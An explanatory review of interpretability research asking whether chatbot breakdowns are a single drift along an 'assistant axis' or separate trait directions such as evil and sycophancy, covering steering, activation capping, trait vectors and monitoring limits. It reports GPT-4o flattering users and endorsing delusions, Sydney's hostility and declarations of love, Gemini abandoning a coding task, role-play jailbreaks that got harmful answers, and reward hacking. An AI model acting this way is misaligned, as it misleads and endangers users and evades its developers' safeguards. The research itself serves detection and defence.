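# One assistant axis or many trait directions: what moves inside a language model when a chatbot breaks down

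## Three kinds of chatbot breakdown and the question they raise

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a large language model that people use through a chat window. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its developer has trained it to answer as a helpful, even-tempered assistant, which it usually does. A breakdown is a sustained departure from that behavior in a chatbot that the public is using, such as a long run of hostility, infatuation, self-reproach or agreement with a user's delusions, rather than one bad answer. Researchers have begun to look for the causes in the numbers a model computes as it writes. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a single pattern that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual assistant manner. Other work has found a separate pattern for each of several traits, including evil and sycophancy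 (flattering and agreeing with the user). It remains unclear whether breakdowns that look so different are the same event inside the model.

Three cases show how chatbot breakdowns vary. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, argued with testers about what year it was and then told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, as Pringle (2023) reported in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*. In June 2025 Google's Gemini gave up on a user's coding project, called the code cursed and recommended "a more competent assistant". The news site Futurism collected this and similar episodes, which a Google product lead attributed to a looping bug. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after reports that it endorsed destructive ideas and, according to VentureBeat (2025), "outright delusions".

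The GPT-4o case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of it. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finished it the next day, changed the chatbot's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday 28 April started a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering users, the updated chatbot validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

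In its early assessment, OpenAI traced the sycophancy to training. The company has a model write answers, scores them on several measures, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on the usual tests, and a small trial group liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

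Bing went wrong during particular conversations, whereas OpenAI's update changed the model before any conversation began. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, reported the problems in long sessions of 15 or more questions and suggested that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone.

### The assistant as a trained character

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text. To predict well, it must represent whoever is speaking. Continuing a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum, for example, requires capturing how that person argues and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls these learned characters "personas". The result of pre-training is a base model, which will continue almost any text in almost any voice.

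In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" until the Assistant's replies suit them. They first use examples of good answers, then the kind of scoring that went wrong at OpenAI. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training mostly selects and refines one of the characters the model has already learned. They don't claim the idea is original, and they say they are unsure how complete an account it gives.

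In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) used the same idea to give an early explanation of Sydney. They pointed out that a chatbot's opening instructions describe its character only briefly, and that everything said afterwards extends or overwrites the description. A user can therefore shift the model into another role without meaning to. Fiction is full of rejected lovers and of machines that turn on people to protect themselves, so a conversation that sets up either story makes the matching character a likely continuation. The explanation is plausible, but they measured nothing inside a model, and they wrote mainly about base models, whereas Bing's chatbot did not run on a base model.

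A chatbot can break down without leaving its default Assistant character. Researchers call movement away from that character during a conversation persona drift. Drift is measured from the character that training produced, whereas breakdown is measured from the conduct the developer wanted, and the two can differ. After the April update, flattery was part of GPT-4o's default character, so a flattering reply need not have involved any drift.

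Gemini's self-reproach may be a similar case. Marks and colleagues suggest that such emotional language appears because the model represents the Assistant as human-like and predicts that a human who kept failing would be upset. On that reading, the model is still playing the Assistant. Results from Gemma, Google's family of openly released models, give this some support. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training made expressions of distress more common in Gemma but rarer in two other families, Qwen and OLMo.

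### Activations, directions and projections

To test such readings, researchers need to measure a model's internal state at a given moment. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Two of the models that Lu and colleagues studied, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, have 64 and 80 layers. At each layer the model holds a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the activation. Each layer uses this list to compute an update, adds the update to the list and passes the result on. The running total is called the residual stream.

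A list of numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space. A direction is a fixed arrow in that space that researchers take to represent a concept or a way of behaving. Researchers often find a direction by averaging the activations over many replies of one kind, averaging them over replies of a contrasting kind, and subtracting one average from the other.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and that they average (4, 5) when the model answers as its default assistant and (1, 1) when it plays other characters. The difference is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Dividing it by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), a toy version of the assistant axis. An activation's projection on the axis measures how far along the axis it lies. We calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The projection is 0.6 × 4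 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 for the default assistant's average and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 for the other characters' average.

Now suppose the model breaks down in two ways. Hostile replies are at (0, 5), and self-reproachful ones are at (4, 2). Let the direction for hostility be (−1, 0) and for self-reproach (0, −1).

| Reply | Activation | Projection on assistant axis | Projection on hostility | Projection on self-reproach |
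|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (4, 5) | 6.4 | −4 | −5 |
| Hostile | (0, 5) | 4.0 | 0 | −5 |
| Self-reproachful | (4, 2) | 4.0 | −4 | −2 |
| Hostile, after steering | (1.44, 6.92) | 6.4 | −1.44 | −6.92 |

Both breakdowns lower the projection on the assistant axis from 6.4 to 4.0, so someone watching only that number would know that something had happened but not which breakdown it was. They could distinguish the two by looking at the projections on the trait directions.

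Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). For arrows of length 1, it is the same multiply-and-add sum. Here the cosine with the assistant axis is −0.6 for hostility and −0.8 for self-reproach, so both point partly away from the assistant, although their cosine with each other is 0. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so researchers take even moderate values seriously.

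The table's last row shows steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. The resulting changes in the text show whether the direction helps to produce a behaviour or merely accompanies it. In the example, adding 2.4 units of the assistant axis to the hostile reply returns its monitored projection to exactly 6.4, the default value. The reply's hostility recovers only partly, to −1.44 compared with −4 for the default.

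All of this assumes that a straight line can represent something as loose as "being the assistant". Lu and colleagues themselves think this assumption is probably flawed, and that some of what makes up the Assistant may not be linear or may never appear in the activations.

### Three possible answers

The simplest account is that all breakdowns are the same movement away from the assistant. The model leaves its trained character, and the conversation determines what replaces it, such as a lover if the talk was of love or a prophet if the talk was of awakening machines. In support, Lu and colleagues found in three different models that the main way in which characters differ lies close to the assistant axis. The projection on this axis also fell in their simulated conversations where a model came to endorse a user's delusions or presented itself as a distressed user's special companion.

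Each breakdown may instead have its own direction. Sycophancy and despair would then be movements along different directions inside the model, and distance from the assistant would be irrelevant. Chen and colleagues, whose method Lu and colleagues adapted, extracted directions for individual traits and used them both to monitor models and to steer them. In its pure form, this account makes the assistant axis useless for detecting breakdowns. In the toy model, a breakdown that moves the default assistant from (4, 5) to (8, 2) covers five units but leaves the projection onto the axis at 6.4, because the movement is at right angles to the axis.

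The remaining account combines the two, so that a breakdown consists of a common movement away from the assistant plus a movement specific to its kind. On this view, leaving the assistant character makes bad conduct possible but doesn't determine what kind of conduct follows. The hostile and self-reproachful replies in the table fit this account, and so, roughly, does Lu and colleagues' interpretation of their own results. They had models adopt a range of characters and then gave them harmful requests. Models tended to comply more often when the character was further from the assistant, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Squaring these correlations shows that distance accounts for only about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in compliance. Much of the rest presumably depends on who the character is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave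 more harmful answers.

One account may not fit every case. Sydney's declarations of love could be drift away from the default character, while Gemini's self-reproach could be a trait of that character. The same behaviour could also have different causes in different models.

The question matters in practice because it affects whether a developer could monitor a model for breakdowns with one number. Anthropic, whose staff worked on the assistant-axis study, presents the axis as a way to detect when a model starts to drift and to keep it in place. If all breakdowns are the same movement along one axis, a developer can detect them by measuring the model's position on that axis and correct them by pushing it back. The measurement wouldn't show which kind of breakdown had occurred, but in this case the kinds would differ little inside the model. If each trait has its own direction, the developer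 needs a monitor and a remedy for every trait, and will miss any trait that nobody thought to measure. If breakdowns combine a shared movement with separate trait movements, one number may serve as a general alarm, but diagnosis needs further measurements, and a push along the axis may leave part of the fault uncorrected. There would also be false alarms, since a model can move away from its assistant manner harmlessly, as when it writes a ghost story on request.

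*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) followed models through additional training and recorded their movement along seven trait directions. One axis accounted for 67 to 98 per cent of the movement, even after a correction for the overlap between the traits. Yet the distance a model had moved along this axis could not, by itself, separate the dangerous versions from the benign ones. These changes came from training rather than conversation, so the result applies to chatbot breakdowns only by analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that the axis with the most movement will identify the harmful changes.

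### Closed weights

Nobody outside the companies concerned can settle the question on the original chatbots, because computing a projection requires the model's activations, and getting those requires running the model from its weights, the learned numbers that define it. Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023), and neither OpenAI nor Google has released the weights of GPT-4, GPT-4o or Gemini. Outside researchers can score what these systems write, but to study internals they look for analogous behaviour in models with open weights.

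The analogy is closer in some cases than in others. Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and note that none is a frontier model and that they ran all three without step-by-step reasoning. Gemma is a fairly close substitute for Gemini in studying self-reproach. Soligo and colleagues gave both Google model families the same prompts and found marked distress in both, but in none of the other models they tested. However, Gemma's replies sometimes became incoherent, which Gemini's did not, and the internal measurements come only from Gemma. These studies include no model as closely related to Sydney, so any claim about what happened inside it in February 2023 is an inference from other models that researchers have induced to behave similarly. No published study appears to have measured hostility, self-reproach and the confirmation of delusions in a single model against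 both the assistant axis and the separate trait directions.

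## How the assistant axis is built and what moves a model along it

To find an assistant axis, researchers record a model's activations when it answers as the assistant and when it plays other characters. Lu and colleagues did this in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of learned numbers.) They repeated the procedure for each model because a direction found in one model's activations has no meaning in another's.

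### From 275 characters to one direction

The researchers first drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Some are ordinary human types, such as an editor or a gamer, and others are stranger, such as an oracle or a hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, which are instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's first message. These prompts told the model to behave as the character. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which makes 1,200 answers per role. The questions, such as one about people who take credit for others' work, were meant to draw different answers from different characters.

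For the default assistant, the researchers asked the model the 240 questions five more times. Four rounds used neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and one used no system prompt.

A model told to play a judge may refuse, or may present itself as an AI that can discuss the law. Lu and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, grade every answer. An answer counted as full role-play if the model took on the character without mentioning that it was an AI, and as partial role-play if the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The researchers discarded the rest, and they kept a role only if it had at least ten answers in one of these two groups.

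They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers. The result for each role is its role vector. The axis itself comes from one subtraction, which they carried out separately at every layer:

assistant axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of all fully played role vectors

The second term averages over the whole cast, so the far end of the axis reflects what the fully played roles have in common rather than any one character. In principle, a different cast could change the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) partly tested this in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* by rebuilding the axis in Qwen from a random sample of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964, about the same as between two of their own runs (0.969). A small sample of the original list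 is therefore enough to recover the axis. The result doesn't show what a different kind of list would give, such as one with fewer ghosts and more bad-tempered or despairing office workers. Lu and colleagues think their list is probably incomplete.

The researchers found a similar direction without using the default assistant. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the role vectors. The resulting direction had a cosine of more than 0.71 with the assistant axis at the middle layer of all three models. This agreement suggests that the axis reflects how the models organise characters and isn't just a by-product of subtracting one set of answers from another. The researchers still recommend subtraction for new models, because the direction of greatest variation may not concern the assistant. In Llama 3.1 70B, that direction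 didn't clearly separate assistant-like characters from the others.

### What steering changes

To test whether the axis influences behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered the models along it, at the middle layer and at every token.

In one experiment they chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. An unsteered model usually accepts such a role while still describing itself as an AI. The researchers asked each model questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", and a judge model classified the speaker. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to drop the AI identity, but what replaced it differed between them:

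- Qwen was the most likely to invent a human being. In the role of a debugger it normally gave its name as Qwen, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.
- Gemma rarely claimed to be human and gave itself nonhuman identities instead.
- Llama took on a new identity more often than the other two, and its identities were evenly split between human and nonhuman.

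Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to a mystical, theatrical style. Gemma, playing a judge, announced, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Qwen sometimes did something similar. When it was playing a debugger and was steered more strongly, it became "C-17" and spoke of praying to a god of code.

Pushing different models away from the assistant in the same way produces different personas. The questions were about identity, so the experiment can't show whether a model that moves away from the assistant also becomes more hostile or despairing.

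The second experiment used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do what its developer forbids. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 from an existing collection covering 44 kinds of harm. Each cast the model as someone likely to comply, such as a criminal hacker, and then asked a harmful question. The three models gave harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the questions came without a character. Steering towards the assistant reduced the rate significantly. The steered models sometimes refused, but more often gave a harmless answer to a related question. When Qwen was playing a hacker and a user asked how to avoid detection, the steered model recommended encryption, strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. Steering away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, perhaps because the prompts already worked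 most of the time.

The researchers also tested whether the axis exists before post-training by extracting it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the corresponding base models. Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times per opening at each steering strength. In the completions, steering towards the assistant made the speaker more likely to be a therapist, a consultant or another supportive professional, and less likely to have a religious or spiritual purpose. The speaker was also more often friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly inherits helpful human characters from pre-training and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, afterwards.

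Steering Gemma towards the assistant made the speaker in its text less likely to be anxious, impatient or stubborn. A self-reproachful Gemma might therefore have moved away from the assistant, but the evidence for this is weak. The judge's category also included laziness and selfishness, and the text described an unspecified speaker rather than a chatbot failing at a task. In Llama, steering towards the assistant instead made openness (being creative or curious) rarer. The Gemma result also does not fit easily with Soligo and colleagues' finding that post-training made expressions of distress more common in Gemma. If post-training had only moved Gemma towards the calm end of this axis, distress should have become rarer.

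### Drift in simulated conversations

Users can also move a chatbot along the axis, without any steering by researchers. To study this, Lu and colleagues had three other language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical talk about AI. They wrote five user characters for each kind, and Kimi K2 supplied 20 topics per character. Each kind had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. One of the therapy characters was a perfectionist graduate student who turned to the chatbot late at night, when no therapist was available. The model under test had no system prompt. The researchers averaged its activations over each reply, then averaged these across conversations at each turn and projected the result onto the axis.

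In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI consciousness, the projection ended much lower. The pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, though its strength varied by model. Llama drifted most in the philosophical conversations. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, which the researchers attribute to requests for particular creative voices.

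They then looked at which user messages came before replies with a low projection on the axis. They used an embedding model to turn each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and predicted from these numbers where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The predictions accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in position (R-squared), but only 10 per cent of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

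If the researchers are right, the model's position on the axis depends little on its previous position. A long conversation about loneliness keeps the model far from the assistant because each new message is about loneliness. However, the predictions used only the user's message and left out the model's previous position, so they didn't compare the two influences directly. The researchers also acknowledge that the messages carry some of the conversation's history. For instance, a user who receives a strange reply may well ask a stranger question next.

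Messages that kept the model near the assistant included technical questions and requests for checklists, editing and practical advice. The model moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, asked for writing in a specific voice, pressed it to reflect on its own processes or demanded an account of its experience. One simulated user wrote "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

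A model that has moved away from the assistant end of the axis can move back during the same conversation. In one test, a jailbreak cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and its projection onto the axis dropped. The projection dropped further when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough explanations, it returned to the assistant's range. The researchers then asked for help getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the runs, although it had answered every earlier unethical question.

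The finding that coding keeps a model near the assistant may hold only for short exchanges. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations in long coding sessions where the model worked as an agent. Some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Compacting the earlier conversation did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the intended manner. This fits the idea that recent text matters most. The benchmark relies on a judge's scores, so it doesn't show where these models would lie on an assistant axis.

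Simulated users are a weakness of the original experiment. They had instructions to keep most messages to two sentences and to avoid politeness, but people who confide in a chatbot often write longer, politer messages. Researchers read all the transcripts to check that they seemed natural, but Lu and colleagues accept that the conversations probably differ from real ones and suggest repeating the experiment with human participants.

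### Activation capping

Steering a model towards the assistant all the time may damage its abilities, as Anthropic notes in its summary of the research. Activation capping intervenes only when the projection on the axis falls below a set floor. At each layer where Lu and colleagues apply it, they update the activation as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant axis with a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, and τ is the floor. If the projection is 3 and the floor is 5, the difference is 3 − 5 = −2, and the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2. Subtracting −2 times v adds 2 times v, which moves the activation 2 units towards the assistant and raises its projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and the activation doesn't change.

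Despite its name, this capping operation sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one. It applies them along other directions to the tokens a model writes while reasoning, to reduce reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Like ordinary steering, either limit changes a layer's activations only along the chosen direction, although later layers may respond to the change.

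To choose the floor, Lu and colleagues examined the projections of 912,000 answers from the model, some given as the default assistant and some with other identities or traits. Of the values they tried, the 25th percentile gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. This is close to the default assistant's average, so many ordinary answers should fall slightly below the floor and receive a small push. The method therefore probably intervenes more often than describing it as an emergency brake suggests.

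Capping a single layer had too little effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They cut the rate of harmful answers to the 1,100 jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, according to Lu and colleagues, or by roughly 50 per cent, according to Anthropic. The models' scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. The researchers tested emotional intelligence because they suspected that capping might weaken it.

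These results are good for such a simple intervention, but limited. If nearly 90 per cent of jailbreaks succeed without capping, more than a third still succeed after a 60 per cent reduction. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings using the same tests on which they report the results, which tends to make the results look better than they are. They give no benchmark results for capping in Gemma, the closest of the three models to Gemini. The test also covers only deliberate attacks. The evidence on conversations that go wrong without one comes from a few case studies, in which capping removed the harmful replies when the researchers replayed the same user messages.

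Capping along the direction of greatest variation among the roles reduced harmful answers less than capping along the assistant axis did, in both Qwen and Llama. Two directions with a high cosine similarity can therefore differ in how much capping along them reduces harmful answers.

### Other extractions of the axis

Yoo and colleagues came closest to a replication. They used Qwen again but extracted an axis in each of 31 languages. They translated the role prompts and questions, had the model answer them, and applied the same filter and subtraction. The cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, tended to have axes closer to the English one.

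Part of the difference may be noise. In the languages with the least web text, only 38 per cent of answers counted as full role-play, compared with 82 per cent in the best-represented group. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol produced the translations, and nobody checked them. But two separate extractions in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so noise of that kind can't explain a value of 0.378. The Chinese axis had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, even though Chinese is plentiful on the web and Qwen's developer is Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's assistant may include an element of rule-following in Chinese that it lacks in English, but they could not test this without the training data.

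The steering results did carry over to other languages. Yoo and colleagues combined a role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear and useful help in 51.1 per cent of cases. Steering towards the assistant lowered this to 22.9 per cent and steering away raised it to 57.7 per cent, so steering towards the assistant again had a much larger effect. When they steered away, an axis built from the language of the conversation increased harmful help by 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did, a small but statistically reliable difference.

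In all 30 other languages, the default assistant's average projection on the English axis was below the floor that works for English. Capping at that floor would shift the model's activations even when it was behaving normally, and a monitor with the same threshold would treat ordinary answers in those languages as drift. A monitor that relies on this projection alone therefore needs at least a separate threshold for each language.

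Other researchers have adapted the method without repeating the whole study. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) built an assistant axis from role-play across 88 traits to compare it with a direction for refusing harmful requests. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) used principal components of role vectors to look for deception and sycophancy. These papers show that the method is easy to reuse, but they are weaker evidence than a new test of drift or capping would be. Lu and colleagues called for tests on frontier models, on models trained to reason step by step, and on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Yoo and colleagues repeated the extraction in Qwen, but that meets only a small part of this request.

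The axis may also measure, in part, a more general difference between answering a question and telling a story. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction by subtracting activations during role-play from activations as the assistant, but used it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true assistant direction. The study also broke activations down into smaller components, called features, and steered the model with some that distinguish the assistant from a story. These features also moved the model between the assistant and role-played characters, even though most were nearly inactive when it was answering as the assistant.

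## How trait vectors are built and what they track

Researchers build a trait vector by comparing a model that is showing one trait, such as evil or sycophancy, with the same model when it isn't. The assistant axis instead comes from comparing a model's default character with many other characters. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) describes the method for building trait vectors, and many later studies reuse its procedure or prompts. If each kind of breakdown has its own direction inside a model, this method is the obvious way to look for it.

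### From a description of evil to a vector

The procedure starts with a trait and a short description of it in ordinary language. For evil, it describes a character that actively tries to harm or manipulate people. The researchers then need five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt instructing the model to show the trait and one instructing it not to. They also need 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash.

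The model answers all 20 questions under all ten prompts. This produces 200 answers, half of them written under instructions to be evil, according to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026). In an example from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), the evil answer to the wallet question is to keep the cash and return the empty wallet.

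As with the assistant axis, a judge model filters the answers. It scores each one from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers drop answers that don't show what their prompt asked for. They then subtract one group's average activation from the other's:

evil vector = average activation of the evil answers − average activation of the opposing answers

The result is one vector for every layer. Chen and colleagues chose which layer to use by steering the model at every fourth layer and looking for the strongest effect. In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, they chose layer 20 for evil and sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination (making up facts). In Llama 3.1 8B, they used layer 16 for all three.

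Building a vector for a new trait requires only new prompts and questions, which a language model can write. Izawa and colleagues had GPT-5 write them for a trait they called "loser", meaning chronic helplessness.

### Predicting what a model will do

A projection needs only an activation, so researchers can compute it from the prompt before the model has written anything. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used trait vectors to help people anticipate how a personalised chatbot would behave. In its test, a language model wrote system prompts that called for a trait at five levels of strength, with five prompts per level. The trait vector scores rose roughly in line with the level, which shows that the vectors can measure how strongly a prompt asks for a trait. The test did not compare the scores with the chatbot's answers, and it is weaker evidence about breakdowns, in which nobody instructs the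 chatbot to be hostile or despairing.

Trait vectors can also track how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) changes a model. Researchers compare the model's average activation before and after fine-tuning and project the difference onto a trait vector. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between this shift and how much the model later showed the trait. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen2.5 14B, one trained on an evil character's answers and the other on incorrect health advice. The version trained on the evil character's answers moved further along the evil vector and behaved more evilly afterwards.

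Chen and colleagues also proposed screening training data by projecting the examples onto the trait vectors before training and looking closely at any dataset that scores high. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues gave this method a hard test. They took 12 facts from recent news that Qwen3.6 27B already preferred to the false alternative, and made two sets of training answers asserting the false version of each. For one set, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training.

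For 11 of the 12 facts, the first set made the model give more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Yet the two sets had similar projections on all eight trait vectors the researchers used, including evil. Both scored higher than matched true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the vectors did distinguish false data from true. They did better than conventional filters, which flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any of these datasets, but a developer who relied on the vectors would still have misjudged which set would do more harm in training.

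### What steering does to evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Researchers can subtract a trait vector to suppress a trait or add it to produce one. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested sycophancy and hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Subtracting the vector while the model generated text brought the trait score below 6 per cent in every case. Coherence stayed above 89 per cent except for hallucination in Llama, where it fell to 40 per cent at the strongest setting. However, these ordinary chat models scored only 4 to 34 per cent before steering, so there was little of either trait to remove.

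Preventing a trait is harder when the model is being trained on bad examples. Chen and colleagues suggested adding the trait vector during training and removing it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, less change to the weights is needed to produce it. Without this steering, Tang and colleagues' models scored 89 to 100 per cent on the trait after training. With the strongest steering, sycophancy fell to 27.9 per cent in Llama but only to 59.8 and 76.4 per cent in the two Qwen models, and hallucination never fell below 70 per cent.

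Adding a trait vector to an ordinary model makes its text incoherent sooner than subtracting one does. Izawa and colleagues measured how much of a trait they could produce while coherence stayed at 80 out of 100 or better. In Qwen2.5 7B, with the vector added at the layer Chen and colleagues recommend, the average was 14.3 out of 100 for evil and 22.7 for sycophancy. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed even after the text had stopped making sense. Lu and colleagues relied partly on similar tests to judge that activation capping does little damage. Capping is probably less likely to make text incoherent, since it pushes a model towards its usual behaviour rather than away from it.

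Steering can also have unintended effects. When Tang and colleagues used the hallucination vector during training, Qwen2.5 7B's compliance with a set of harmful requests fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent, while its hallucination score remained at 77.3 per cent. The vector affected refusal far more than hallucination. Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but harmful compliance dropped in all three models.

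### Whether traits move together when training goes wrong

Chen and colleagues found that training a model on incorrect solutions to maths problems made it more evil. Incorrect maths solutions aren't malicious, so this result suggests that training can change a trait it doesn't target.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built on it by training Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A trivia answer could place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid or, at the highest level, floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Training on the mildest maths errors led to misaligned answers on 4 per cent of unrelated questions, and training on the most extreme led to over 60 per cent. The researchers then asked each trained model 50 neutral questions and projected its answers onto the eight trait vectors. Dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism moved most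 in all four subjects, and they moved further as the training answers became more wrong.

Several traits rose together, but by different amounts. This pattern fits a model that has learned to state confidently things it has reason to think are false. A model that had only moved away from its assistant character might instead show a broad rise in bad traits.

Trait projections also move together partly because the vectors overlap. If two trait vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving an activation 10 units along one raises its projection on the other by 6, whether or not the second trait appears in the text. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similarity of about 0.6 between its vectors for nervous and careless, though steering with the nervous vector alone still affected nervousness more than carelessness. Projections that rise together are therefore weaker evidence of a common cause than they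 look, unless the researchers correct for overlap. The study of seven trait directions discussed earlier corrected for it and still found that one axis accounted for most of the movement.

Tang and colleagues found that models complied with more harmful requests after training on hallucinated answers than after training on sycophantic ones. Llama complied with 8 per cent of harmful requests after the sycophancy training and 61 per cent after the hallucination training. The figures were 20 and 72 per cent for the smaller Qwen model and 48 and 91 per cent for the larger one. Hallucination may lead to harmful compliance in a way that sycophancy doesn't, or the hallucination data may have moved the models further in a shared direction. Compliance rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

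The broadest evidence concerns behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time, using instructions, examples or training, and had a judge model score the answers for all the others. The average effect on the other traits was about a quarter of the effect on the intended one. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half of the variance. The models also changed in characteristic ways whichever trait the researchers targeted, and in Qwen3.5 9B this shared change made behaviour more like the base model's.

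The evidence favours the mixed account. A shared drift back towards the base model is roughly what one would expect if models were losing their assistant character, and the clusters and remaining variance leave plenty of room for separate traits. But the side effects of fine-tuning were often lopsided. For example, raising spitefulness changed a model's style of reasoning far more than changing its style of reasoning affected spitefulness. The cosine similarity between two vectors is the same in either order, so overlap alone can't easily explain this difference.

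Different breakdowns may depend on the same few components and still correspond to different directions in the activations. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Izawa and colleagues found that the same three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B contributed most to all six traits they studied, which included evil, sycophancy, humour and helplessness. Switching off these heads, along with others in nearby layers, sharply reduced the traits but left the text coherent. In larger models of other designs, they found such heads in several layers rather than one.

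### What the prompts put into a vector

A trait vector captures every consistent difference between the two groups of answers, whether or not it belongs to the trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) follows Chen and colleagues' method for sycophancy and hallucination, and its opposing prompt only encourages the model to be helpful. A vector built that way may partly measure how far the model is from its normal helpful manner, which would bring the vector closer to the assistant axis. The vector also depends on the questions, so if most of them invite the model to cheat somebody, the evil vector will mostly represent cheating.

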